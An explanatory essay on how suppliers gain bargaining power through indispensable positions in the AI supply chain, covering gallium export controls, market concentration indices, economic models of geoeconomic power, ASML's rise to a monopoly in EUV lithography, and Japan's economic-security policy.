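# Making oneself indispensable in the AI supply chain as a bargaining strategy

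## What makes a supplier indispensable

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a supply chain that runs from refined metals through chip factories to data centres. At several points along it, one company or country supplies nearly everyone. Some governments and firms try to gain such a position, hoping that customers who cannot do without them will protect them, or at least listen to them. The strategy works only if the supplier is indispensable, meaning that its customers cannot replace it at a bearable cost within the time that matters to them.

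China dominates the supply of gallium, a soft metal used in semiconductors for power supplies, radar and optical links. The world produced only about 909 tonnes in 2025, and the economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts China's share at 99 percent. The Chinese government began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023. In 2024 it banned sales to the United States, and the price outside China rose sharply. Both measures are export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of a good abroad or require the seller to get permission first. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, then extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*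 (2026) reports that a separate clause barring sales to American military users stayed in force.

### From refined metal to finished model

Making an AI system starts with minerals. China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths and processes 90 percent. Engineers then design chips with specialised software, and three firms hold 74 percent of that market.

Chip factories print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, a step called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Most chip designers own no factory and hire one, called a foundry. The largest by far is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Akimitsu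 puts Taiwan's share of production of the most advanced processors at 92 percent.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Three firms make essentially all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. TSMC also does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and processor into one unit.

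The finished chips go into data centres. No company dominates the supply of electricity to them, but a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. Developers do most large training runs on rented cloud computers. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

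No single supplier dominates data, meaning the text, images and other records from which a model learns. But Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that European competition authorities list access to data among the ways established firms could shut out newcomers. Many providers compete to supply the models themselves. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the largest provider handled 19 percent of usage in July 2026 and no other reached 16 percent.

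### Large, expensive and important suppliers

Market share measures what customers buy today, so it doesn't show what they would do if a supplier refused to sell to them. TSMC's 72.5 percent share covers chips of every generation, including older kinds that other foundries also make. A buyer of older chips who lost TSMC could turn to those foundries, at least if they had spare capacity. A buyer of advanced packaging for AI processors would find very little elsewhere.

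Advanced packaging is therefore a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that one or very few suppliers hold and for which no ready substitute exists. A stage can be a chokepoint even if no single supplier in it is indispensable. High-bandwidth memory, for example, is a chokepoint with three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If Micron alone stopped selling to a customer, that customer could buy from SK Hynix or Samsung if they had spare capacity. If the South Korean government stopped SK Hynix and Samsung from exporting, only Micron would remain. So South Korea can be indispensable in memory even where neither of its firms is.

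A product's importance does not by itself make its supplier indispensable. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of the M240 machine gun. Infantry platoons cannot do without it, but most countries can build or buy one so easily that supplying it gives nobody leverage over them. Ding and Dafoe call goods "dependency-strategic" only if they are essential, have few substitutes and come from so few sources that an adversary could plausibly cut them off.

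A country can drift into dependence on a concentrated source because a firm that imports a component considers its own losses from a possible cutoff, but not the losses to the rest of the economy or to the army. The firm therefore buys more from that source than the country would want. This happened with gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each gave up production when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and each decision made commercial sense by itself.

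Price is a poor guide to whether a good is indispensable. High-end fashion is expensive, but an economy can run without it, while gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost but can be essential to making it. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that a one percent rise in an input's price raises the product's unit cost by one percent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up a thousandth of a product's cost, tripling its price adds about 0.2 percent to the total. The supplier of such an input can do little harm to its customers by charging more, but it can hurt them badly by withholding the input, because they cannot make the product without it.

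Strategic autonomy, the defensive counterpart of indispensability, means not depending on other states for essentials. Japan's economic-security policy pursues both, but a state can have one without the other. Companies have announced projects to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. If the projects succeed, those countries will gain autonomy in gallium and China will lose much of its hold on the supply, but none of the six will become indispensable as a result.

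### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman, a German-born economist, explained in 1945 how trade turns into political power. His book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* drew on Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours in the 1930s. The same flow of goods may be a few percent of a large country's trade and nearly half of a small one's. Both lose if the trade stops, but the small country loses far more in proportion, so the large one can threaten to stop it. A government that understands this can steer its trade towards smaller partners and later exploit their dependence.

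Hirschman called this the influence effect. He also described a supply effect, in which a state uses trade to stockpile what it needs and to shift its purchases to reliable partners. A commentator on interest.co.nz sees the supply effect again in the stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

In Hirschman's main example the large country held the power, but by his reasoning power belongs to the side that needs the trade less, and size is only one factor in which side that is. A small state that sells something a large one cannot get elsewhere can therefore hold power over it, which is why the idea attracts countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan. How much this power helps in a negotiation depends on what each side would lose if talks failed.

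Hirschman studied pairs of countries. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) studied networks, and coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of its control over central points in an economic network to coerce or watch others. They distinguish this from two more familiar kinds of power: a large economy's ability to shut others out of its home market, and a seller's hold over a buyer who has no other source. Networks create this further kind of power because they tend to centralise. Each new participant gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses, and the hub is then hard for any one participant to leave on its own. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks instruct one another to make payments. Banks built it for efficiency, and governments later used it to coerce and watch others. It served about 500 firms in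 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

Farrell and Newman describe two such uses. Through the "chokepoint effect" a state denies others access to a hub, and through the "panopticon effect" it gathers information from what passes through. To do either, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to act. The United States, for instance, could collect information from internet companies on its soil but lacked the institutions to order them to cut other countries off.

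Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to fade. They argued that interdependence creates many hubs and mutual vulnerabilities, and that gaps in a network fill over time. Farrell and Newman answer that the important networks have grown more centralised, at least over the short to medium term. Gallium fits their view so far, since its production became more concentrated between 2020 and 2025. The recovery projects now under way are what Keohane and Nye would predict, but few have had time to show results.

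Their framework fits some parts of the AI supply chain better than others. EUV lithography resembles a hub, since every maker of the most advanced chips has to go through ASML. Gallium is closer to the older case of a buyer with no alternative seller. Drezner (2020) offers a looser definition in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*. It covers any actor that exploits its position in a network for a bargaining advantage, so it fits both cases more easily and includes companies as well as states.

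### Counting sellers

Hirschman also devised a measure of concentration in 1945. Orris Herfindahl arrived at it independently a few years later, and economists now call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers, with each share in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so large sellers count for much more than small ones. A single seller with the whole market scores the maximum of 10,000. In contract chipmaking, TSMC's 72.5 percent contributes 5,256 points. Samsung had 5.9 percent and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4 percent in the same quarter, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), and together they add only 64. The remaining firms are all smaller than SMIC and could add at most about 90,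 so the index is roughly 5,300 to 5,400.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score. The last column of the table shows this number for the scores that Akimitsu calculated or collected for stages of the AI supply chain as of July 2026.

| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
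| Gallium production (by country) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Frontier models (by usage) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Most public argument about monopoly in AI concerns cloud computing and models, which score below that threshold, while the physical stages behind them score far above it. The figures vary in quality. The gallium score is based on official statistics, but the score for models is based on one day of data from one routing service.

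### Gallium and cloud computing

Gallium makes China indispensable to any buyer who needs the metal this year. No other country produces a meaningful amount, and Akimitsu finds no material substitute. China's position is weaker over a longer period, because refiners recover gallium as a by-product of alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and other countries could do the same. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. One assessment that Akimitsu cites puts the potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production. Existing plants would need recovery equipment, but investors hesitate to pay for it because Chinese producers could cut prices until a newcomer failed. A government can remove that obstacle by guaranteeing purchases or a minimum price, though the new capacity would still take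 years to arrive.

Cloud computing, by contrast, is an enormous market in which new customers have real choice. Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and over a year Google gained three percentage points of the market while Amazon lost three (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Amazon's quarterly cloud revenue of $46 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*) was about 27 percent of that spending. By the definition, none of the large providers is indispensable to the market as a whole.

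An existing customer may depend heavily on its provider even when there are many rivals. A company that has built its software around one provider's services has to rewrite much of it and move its data before it can leave, so it remains dependent for as long as the move would take. Marciniak lists switching costs and poor interoperability among the sources of lock-in. The index doesn't measure this dependence because it counts sellers and contains no information about what a buyer must do to switch.

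The score also depends on which companies count as one seller. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with one another, but all three answer to the United States government, so a foreign ministry that fears an American cutoff should treat them as a single supplier. Their combined 67 percent share then contributes almost 4,500 points by itself, three times the score that Akimitsu reports for cloud. He finds a similar gap among developers of frontier models, where the score is about 490 by firm and above 5,500 by country.

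Akimitsu replies to such worries that he defined his markets narrowly, as single steps that users cannot avoid, so a high score marks a real bottleneck. This is reasonable for packaging or lithography. But the judgement that a step is unavoidable comes from knowledge of the technology, and the index does not test it. The score also doesn't measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. EUV lithography and gallium score within 200 points of each other, but a customer cut off from gallium can wait for alumina refiners to install equipment of a known kind, while a chipmaker cut off from ASML has no other seller of EUV machines that could expand its output.

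## How dependence becomes bargaining power

A chipmaker that can buy EUV machines only from ASML depends on ASML. Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision because that party fears losing what one supplies. Dependence becomes leverage only if four conditions hold.

1. The buyer needs the input.
2. The buyer cannot replace it soon.
3. The seller would really cut off the supply.
4. The seller can bear the consequences.

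The threat works only when all four are true, because the buyer is then better off conceding something than losing the supply.

### Why some threats fail

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) recounts that Ford ran short of magnets and temporarily closed a car factory after China restricted exports of rare earths in April 2025. The American government soon agreed to lower its tariffs in return for a suspension of the restrictions. If Ford had been able to build the same car without the magnets, the shortage would have cost it some money and gained Beijing little.

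Buyers needed Chinese medical masks in early 2020 but could soon replace them. That January the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and American producers met less than a tenth of demand. When Beijing kept masks back for its own people, American shops ran out. But masks take little capital to make, and by summer they were plentiful again. A rare-earth mine, by comparison, typically takes nine years to reach production. How long a buyer goes without also depends on how much stock it holds and on what Marciniak calls qualification periods, in which a manufacturer tests a new supplier's product before relying on it.

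A seller's threat to stop deliveries may also be a bluff, because the seller would then have to find other customers, perhaps at a lower price. Once a buyer has refused a demand, carrying out the threat only leaves the seller worse off, and a buyer who foresees this has reason to refuse. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) argues that a great power deals with many countries over many years. If it backs down once, the others may expect it to back down again, so it has a reason to carry out a threat even at a loss. This reasoning is weaker for a supplier that has few customers and would use its position only once.

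A seller may intend to carry out its threat but be unable to bear the losses. American tariffs on Canada show how uneven such losses can be. A tariff threatens a country with the loss of a market instead of a supply, but the logic is the same. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect them. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, estimate that a break in trade between the two countries would reduce Canada's economic activity by about a tenth and that of the United States by about one percent or less. They modelled such a break for every pair among eighty economies, and in the median pair one side would lose more than four times as much as the other.

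By that measure Washington has enormous power over Ottawa. But the Trump administration exempted most Canadian goods from its 25 percent tariff, and by December 2025 the effective rate was only 3.1 percent. Fishman attributes this to the damage at home, which one economist put at about $700 per American household. Canada had far more to lose, but the American government was unwilling to accept its own smaller losses.

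Chinese rare earths are a much stronger source of bargaining power. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of just one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion.

Buyers, too, consider more than money. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models bargaining in which the outcome depends on the political pressure that shortages and lost export markets create. The threatened country also has an advantage that depends on the strength of an informal norm against giving in to coercion. A government that cares about this norm may refuse a demand that would be cheaper to accept.

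### The gap between having the supply and losing it

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turn the buyer's choice into a definition of power. A dominant state, which they call a hegemon, makes a foreign firm or government an offer that it can take or leave. A buyer that accepts keeps the supply but has to do something it would rather not do, such as pay more, drop a rival's technology or make a political concession. A buyer that refuses escapes the demand but loses the supply, and has to do as well as it can with what remains. What it is left with is its outside option. It accepts as long as

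value with the supply − cost of the demand ≥ value of the outside option

The most the state can ask for is therefore the difference between the two values, and the three economists define power as that difference.

A supplier can widen the gap by making its product more useful or by making the alternatives worse. It can sometimes do both by charging less. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) show that a state seeking power may prefer to subsidise its exports, whereas an ordinary monopolist raises its price. Cheap imports discourage other countries from building their own industry, which leaves them with worse alternatives later. Gallium fits this pattern, whether or not Beijing planned it, since producers elsewhere closed when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

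The gap is an upper limit on what a seller can get. It measures how much the buyer needs the input and how hard the input would be to replace, but it reflects little of the seller's side. In the model, the state threatens firms one at a time, and each firm is so small that cutting it off costs the seller nothing. Cutting off a whole country, or one of the few large chipmakers, would cost the seller revenue. The take-it-or-leave-it offer also favours the seller, because a buyer that could haggle would keep part of the gap.

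States that control many goods have a further advantage. In the framework, suppliers often cannot enforce payment and can only respond to a customer who cheats them by refusing to sell to it. A hegemon can arrange for a customer who cheats one supplier to lose all of them. This makes cheating much less attractive, so suppliers can safely lend and sell more. The customer gains from this, and the hegemon can demand concessions worth up to that gain. The economists' example is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans, construction and trade. Unless it joins a coalition, a country with a single indispensable product cannot combine threats this way and can bargain only with the gap that product creates.

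### A number for one input

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger also derive a way to estimate the gap from trade data. For an input that the buyer's country does not make at all, their formula simplifies to

power = [β / (1 − β)] × s × [−ln(1 − ω)] / (σ − 1)

Here s is the input's share of the country's spending on all inputs, and ω is the share of the supply that the seller controls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher when buyers can more easily swap one foreign source for another. Returns to scale are described by β. When β is 0.8, a producer that uses one percent more of every input makes about 0.8 percent more output. The result is roughly the fraction of profits that the country's producers would lose in a cutoff.

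Suppose an input accounts for 2 percent of spending (s = 0.02), substitution is moderate (σ = 3), β = 0.8, and the seller controls 95 percent of the supply. After a cutoff, the buyer has only the sources that supplied the other 5 percent. The effective price of the input, meaning the cost of getting the same use from it as before, rises by a factor of (1 / 0.05)^(1 / (σ − 1)), which is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. Since the input is only 2 percent of spending, overall costs rise by about 3 percent. Profits fall about four times as fast as costs rise, because β / (1 − β) is 4, so power is about 0.120.

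| Share controlled (ω) | Rise in effective price | Power | Fall in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.2 times | 0.064 | 6% |
| 0.85 | 2.6 times | 0.076 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 3.2 times | 0.092 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 4.5 times | 0.120 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 10 times | 0.184 | 17% |

These losses are in profits, and national income would fall by much less. If profits are a fifth of income, as they can be in the model when β is 0.8, a 17 percent fall in profits lowers income by about 3 percent.

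A seller's power depends on the share of the market it does not control. Each time that share doubles, the seller's power drops by the same amount (0.028 in this example), so going from 1 percent to 2 percent weakens the seller as much as going from 10 percent to 20. A small second source therefore matters a lot. If a rival grows from 1 percent of the market to 10, the dominant seller still has 90 percent of the market but has lost half its power. Losing another nine points would reduce its power by only about 0.026.

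Most of the power that the dominant seller loses disappears rather than passing to the rival. By the same formula, a seller with 10 percent of the market has power of only about 0.004, because a buyer it cut off could go back to the larger seller. Buyers can therefore become much safer without switching most of their purchases.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) write in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that at 95 percent control a country must accept whatever terms the dominant state demands, while at 85 percent the dominant state's leverage "dissipates rapidly". The formula gives a smaller drop, with a seller at 85 percent keeping almost two-thirds of the power it had at 95. Power falls steeply only close to complete control. The paper's example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after the sanctions of 2014. The paper argues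 that this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 did less damage than many expected. Oil and gas sales to China and India also helped Russia, so it is hard to say how much the new payment links contributed.

Ease of substitution matters at least as much as market share. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, so, all else equal, a seller with the same market share has more than six times as much power in finance as in goods. Domestic production also reduces a seller's power. If the buyer's country does half of its spending on the input at home, the 0.120 in the worked example falls to about 0.049 under the fuller version of the formula.

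### From finance to chips

Clayton and colleagues' main estimates cover whole economies, using 2019 data and dividing all inputs into finance and everything else. They found that American power rests heavily on finance and Chinese power almost entirely on manufacturing. They did not estimate power over AI inputs, and the simple formula fits some of those inputs badly.

The simple formula understates the danger of losing a cheap input. It multiplies everything by the input's share of spending, so a seller with 99 percent of the market for an input that takes a ten-thousandth of spending has a power of only about 0.0009. By this measure, Chinese gallium would be harmless. The Geological Survey's neodymium estimate, however, supports Akimitsu's point that losing even a cheap input can do great damage. The error arises because the formula lets firms make up for a missing input with more of the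 others, but a magnet factory cannot replace neodymium by using more electricity.

The formula overstates the power of a sole supplier. As ω approaches 1, that power goes to infinity, so the formula gives no usable value for ASML's position in EUV lithography. A chipmaker without EUV machines can still make older kinds of chip, so its loss is limited.

The formula also treats the buyer as a country small enough to move its orders to other suppliers without driving up their prices. If a supplier with 90 percent of the market cut off everyone at once, the remaining suppliers could not serve them all. Even one large buyer of high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would have a similar problem if the alternative plants were already full. A second source protects buyers only if it has spare capacity or can add some quickly.

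Clayton and colleagues' estimates are for the medium run. Their model lets firms rearrange their purchases freely after a cutoff, but does not let a country build a new industry. Bhattathiripad and Veetil model the short run, with fixed prices and inputs that cannot replace one another. Neither model shows how leverage changes while a buyer is building a replacement.

### Leverage over time

Suppose a buyer would lose 10 billion dollars a year without an input. Developing a replacement would take 5 years and 15 billion dollars, and the buyer has 1 year of stock. If the seller cut it off today, the buyer would go without the input for 4 years and lose 4 × 10 + 15 = 55 billion dollars in total. It would therefore concede up to 55 billion dollars to keep the supply, if it were sure that one concession would settle the matter.

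Suppose the buyer has already spent the 15 billion and the replacement is 2 years away. The stock again covers one year, so a cutoff would cost the buyer only 10 billion. The money already spent doesn't count toward that cost, because giving in would not bring it back. The most the seller can demand has fallen by more than four-fifths.

The buyer may still be buying everything from the same seller at this point. The seller's market share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be unchanged, so neither would show that the seller had lost most of its leverage.

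In this example, every extra year of stock also lowers the limit by 10 billion. Stockpiling is most attractive for materials like gallium, which cost little compared with the damage a shortage does. It works less well for a service such as cloud computing, which nobody can store.

Spending the 15 billion early is a kind of insurance that lowers the buyer's exposure from 55 billion to 10 billion. If any demand the seller made would be for the maximum, the insurance would be worth buying once the buyer put the chance of a demand above one in three. Sellers affect that estimate by how they behave.

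### Why a supplier may gain by tying its hands

Clayton and colleagues model how customers prepare for coercion they expect. In the model, governments first decide whether to subsidise domestic alternatives or restrict foreign ones, then the hegemon makes its demands, and finally production takes place. The hegemon will take everything a country gains from the foreign service over its outside option, so the country ends up with only the value of that option, however useful the service was. Its government therefore tries to make the outside option as good as possible.

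In the basic version, which concerns financial services, every government bans the hegemon's service and relies on its own. The hegemon then has no power, and the other countries lose the benefits of a shared system. In the general version, countries only move toward this extreme.

The hegemon can do better by committing in advance to take only a small part of what its customers earn. They then keep most of the benefit of buying from it, so they go on buying. Suppose the buyer in the invented example is certain that a demand will come. If it does not prepare, it will have to concede 55 billion. If it prepares, it spends 15 billion and later concedes 10 billion, a total of 25 billion, so it prepares and the seller gets 10 billion. But if the seller could commit never to ask for more than 20 billion, the buyer would save 5 billion by not preparing, and the seller would get 20 billion instead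 of 10 billion. Both sides would gain because the buyer would no longer spend 15 billion on preparation.

Clayton and colleagues see the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly as promises of this kind. Fishman proposes a domestic version, in which Congress would bar sanctions on whole sectors unless it approved them. He notes that every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the one before, despite repeated official warnings against overuse.

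There is good evidence that coercion makes customers look for alternatives. Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by doing more of their own research, according to Clayton and colleagues, who used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports. Countries also look for alternatives before anyone has sanctioned them. China launched its own payment system in 2015 after watching Washington block Russian firms from parts of the American financial system. European governments now fund their own cloud services because they worry that Washington could exploit their reliance on American providers, although, according to Fishman, it has not yet done so.

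The case for restraint is weaker when customers have no safer alternative. The Group of Seven jointly froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and over the next three years the dollar's share of international payments rose at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen. Fishman attributes this to users thinking those currencies were just as exposed to sanctions. If all the suppliers of a product act together, they may lose fewer customers through coercion than the model implies, at least for a while.

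Restraint also makes sense only for a supplier that wants to keep its customers dependent. Under both the Biden and Trump administrations, American controls on advanced chips were instead meant to hold back China's technology. A government with that aim knowingly gives up leverage because it expects the delay to be worth more than any concession it could obtain.

A promise of restraint must also last long enough to affect the buyer's plans. Beijing has never suspended its ban on gallium sales to the United States for more than a year at a time, while new gallium capacity takes several years to build. An American buyer deciding whether to pay for that capacity has to plan for the years after the suspension ends, and Beijing has given no assurance about those years.

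## Planned positions and lucky ones

In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a state can deliberately make other countries dependent on it by selling to them cheaply. Several governments now say they want to do something similar in the AI supply chain. But wanting an indispensable position is different from being able to create one, and the phrase "deliberately cultivated" obscures the difference. In the strict sense, a government has cultivated such a position if it set out to make foreign customers dependent, acted on that aim, and gained the position as a result.

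Many cases meet only part of this definition. A government may subsidise an industry to create jobs and find out decades later that foreigners cannot do without it. Another may spend money to become indispensable but end up with a supplier that has many rivals.

### How ASML came to stand alone

Advocates of the strategy usually point to ASML, which is hard to classify as planned or lucky because the Dutch government helped create the company.

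In the 1970s the Dutch electronics group Philips built a wafer stepper, a machine that prints a chip pattern onto one small area of a silicon wafer after another. By 1983 it needed about 120 million guilders to improve the machine and bring it to market. According to *ASML's founding story* (van Duijn, 2024), written by a historian who advises ASML, Philips wanted to work with Perkin Elmer, the American market leader. It regarded ASM International, a small Dutch maker of chip equipment, as an upstart. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs favoured ASM and had some influence because Philips received a good deal of public money. But the talks with Perkin Elmer failed because Philips hesitated to open its research laboratories to a venture in which it would be the junior partner. Perkin Elmer lost patience and chose a start-up from Liechtenstein. In the spring of 1983 Philips went back to ASM,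 and their joint venture, ASML, opened in April 1984.

Each of ASML's parent companies put in 7.5 million guilders, and a state scheme for technical development added 25 million, five-eighths of the starting money, according to Holland High Tech's *Without this predecessor of the National Growth Fund* (2024). Peter Wennink, a former chief executive, has said that ASML would not have existed without the state funding. Holland High Tech promotes this kind of funding, but the size of the state's share makes the claim easy to believe.

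In 1982 Jan Hillige, who then ran the ministry's industry department, wrote in a letter that he hoped Dutch makers of chip equipment and materials "may capture and retain an international position of strength". The letter appears in Bits&Chips' *How the conception of ASML took some convincing*, an excerpt from van Duijn's doctoral thesis. The ministry's main worry at the time was that the Netherlands would miss out on the growth of microelectronics. Hillige's hope resembles today's strategy, but he seems to have wanted a strong industry, and there is little sign that he saw it as a way to put pressure on other governments.

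ASML almost failed anyway. By 1988 ASM had pulled out and Philips was considering closing the company. Hacker, in *How ASML took over the world*, credits its survival to Gerd Lorenz, a Philips board member rather than a government minister, who worried that Europe was coming to depend on Asia for strategic technology. ASML's first commercial success came three years later.

#### The American consortium

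The research behind EUV lithography came mostly from Japan and the United States. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began working on the idea in 1984. When he presented his first images two years later, the audience did not believe him. American government laboratories took up the work, but the Department of Energy stopped funding their joint programme in the mid-1990s. Intel then organised a consortium of American chipmakers called EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the laboratories in 1997.

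The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon led the world in lithography at the time. American officials did not want research from national laboratories to strengthen them, as VerWey (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. The agreement with the consortium therefore included a "net U.S. benefit" clause that required participants to use the results to support American manufacturing. In practice, the government prevented the consortium from licensing the technology to Japanese toolmakers.

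That left the chipmakers with Silicon Valley Group, an American company with about 5 percent of the lithography market. They did not want to rely on so small a supplier. ASML had about 20 percent, and Intel pushed to let it in. It joined in 1999, over the objections of some American officials. In return, it promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one and to buy 55 percent of the parts in its EUV machines from American suppliers. Hacker describes a narrower commitment, to a research centre and to American parts in machines sold in the United States. He adds that nobody enforced the sourcing promise, and that 80 percent of ASML's spending now goes to suppliers in Europe and the Middle East.

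In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines, which had run short of cash. The US government approved the sale after a long national security review but made ASML sell off an optics unit. The purchase made ASML the largest lithography company in the world, gave it an advantage in winning Intel's business, and left it as the only established toolmaker in the consortium.

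In trying to avoid dependence on Japan, the American government helped create dependence on a single Dutch company. The former head of the consortium later wrote that keeping the Japanese out had "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment". *National Technology Policy in Global Markets* (Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis, 2000), written at the time, presents the project as an example of how hard it is to balance political and economic goals in developing a complex technology.

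#### Rivals who gave up

Exclusion only partly explains why Nikon and Canon fell behind in EUV, because Japan had EUV programmes of its own. The Japanese government funded research directly from 1998. In 2002 it backed a second association, with Nikon and Canon as leading members, to develop the machine itself. By 2003 observers were already saying Japan was trying to catch up. Canon had spent heavily on a rival X-ray technique, and Nikon had bet on electron beams.

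Those bets were reasonable when the companies made them. In 1997 an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to succeed existing lithography. ASML itself was developing an electron-beam machine with an American partner until early 2001. As late as 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

In 2001 toolmakers quoted customers between $15 million and $20 million for an EUV machine, but the first preproduction system, which ASML shipped in 2010, cost $120 million. Canon had decided to give up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011. Chipmakers had tried to keep more than one supplier. Intel, for example, bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to commit Nikon to EUV.

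ASML was also running out of money by 2012. Its three largest customers rescued it by buying 23 percent of its shares and paying for research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. Tung and Wan (2023), in *Organisational Investment*, attribute ASML's success in EUV to this investment programme. The first products with chips made on its EUV machines went on sale in 2019, 35 years after the joint venture began.

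#### Policy or accident?

Dutch policy explains why the Netherlands had a lithography company, but not why that company has no competitor. The monopoly also required Washington to shut out the market leaders and then approve the sale of the only American firm, Nikon and Canon to drop out, and three foreign chipmakers to invest billions of dollars. The Dutch government controlled none of these decisions, so from its point of view the monopoly was mostly luck, although ASML's managers and engineers earned a good part of it. They listened to their customers and bought most of their components from specialists, whereas their Japanese rivals built nearly everything themselves. A TSMC researcher steered them towards printing through a layer of water, while Nikon lost years on a new light source that needed lenses of brittle crystal.

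There may also have been room for only one EUV supplier. Hacker cites an estimate that the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014, and few companies can afford the machines. If there was room for only one, some firm was likely to end up alone, and the accidents determined which.

Japan's experience makes the case for planning look even weaker. It had the inventor, the two leading companies and direct state funding, but it still lost. Its government has since adopted indispensability as an official aim.

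### Japan's two aims

In 2010, after a collision between a Chinese fishing boat and Japanese patrol vessels near disputed islands, China suspended exports of rare earths to Japan. The suspension showed Japan the risks of depending on foreign suppliers. In December 2020 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published a report that proposed two goals for economic security, strategic autonomy and "strategic indispensability". The second meant making Japan impossible to replace in industries that matter to the rest of the world. Akabane (2026), in *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, calls indispensability the offensive concept. The party hoped it would increase Japan's diplomatic influence and help to deter attack.

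Japan's parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022. The act covers the supply of critical goods, the safety of infrastructure, research on critical technologies, and the secrecy of sensitive patents. In Institut Montaigne's *Three Questions to Satoshi Yamada* (2025), Yamada, a Japanese expert on economic security, links the chapter on critical goods to the goal of autonomy and the chapter on research to the goal of indispensability.

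Most of the chip money under the first of these chapters has gone to factories. By September 2025 the government had approved six projects, with grants of up to about 1.7 trillion yen ($11 billion). TSMC and its Japanese partners run two of them, the American firm Micron two, and Kioxia and Western Digital two. Companies that take the money must keep producing for more than ten years, respond to chip shortages, and keep investing in the plant. These conditions protect Japanese buyers but do not make foreign buyers dependent on Japan, and Yamada does not suggest that they do.

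TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto received 476 billion yen, half of its projected capital cost according to Teece and Linden (2023). It makes chips for cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics, using the 12 to 28 nanometre generations (lower numbers are newer). Japan's own logic chips, which process data, had not advanced past 40 nanometres. Akabane thinks the plant will largely achieve its purpose, because Japanese firms supply it with equipment and materials and Japanese manufacturers use its chips.

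#### Rapidus

The Japanese start-up Rapidus is a far more ambitious project. It plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027, using technology licensed from IBM. The government approved 1.722 trillion yen for it between 2022 and 2025, as much as for the six other projects together. Akabane cites critics who doubt that a new company can skip so many generations of chip technology, or reach the scale it would need to compete with TSMC.

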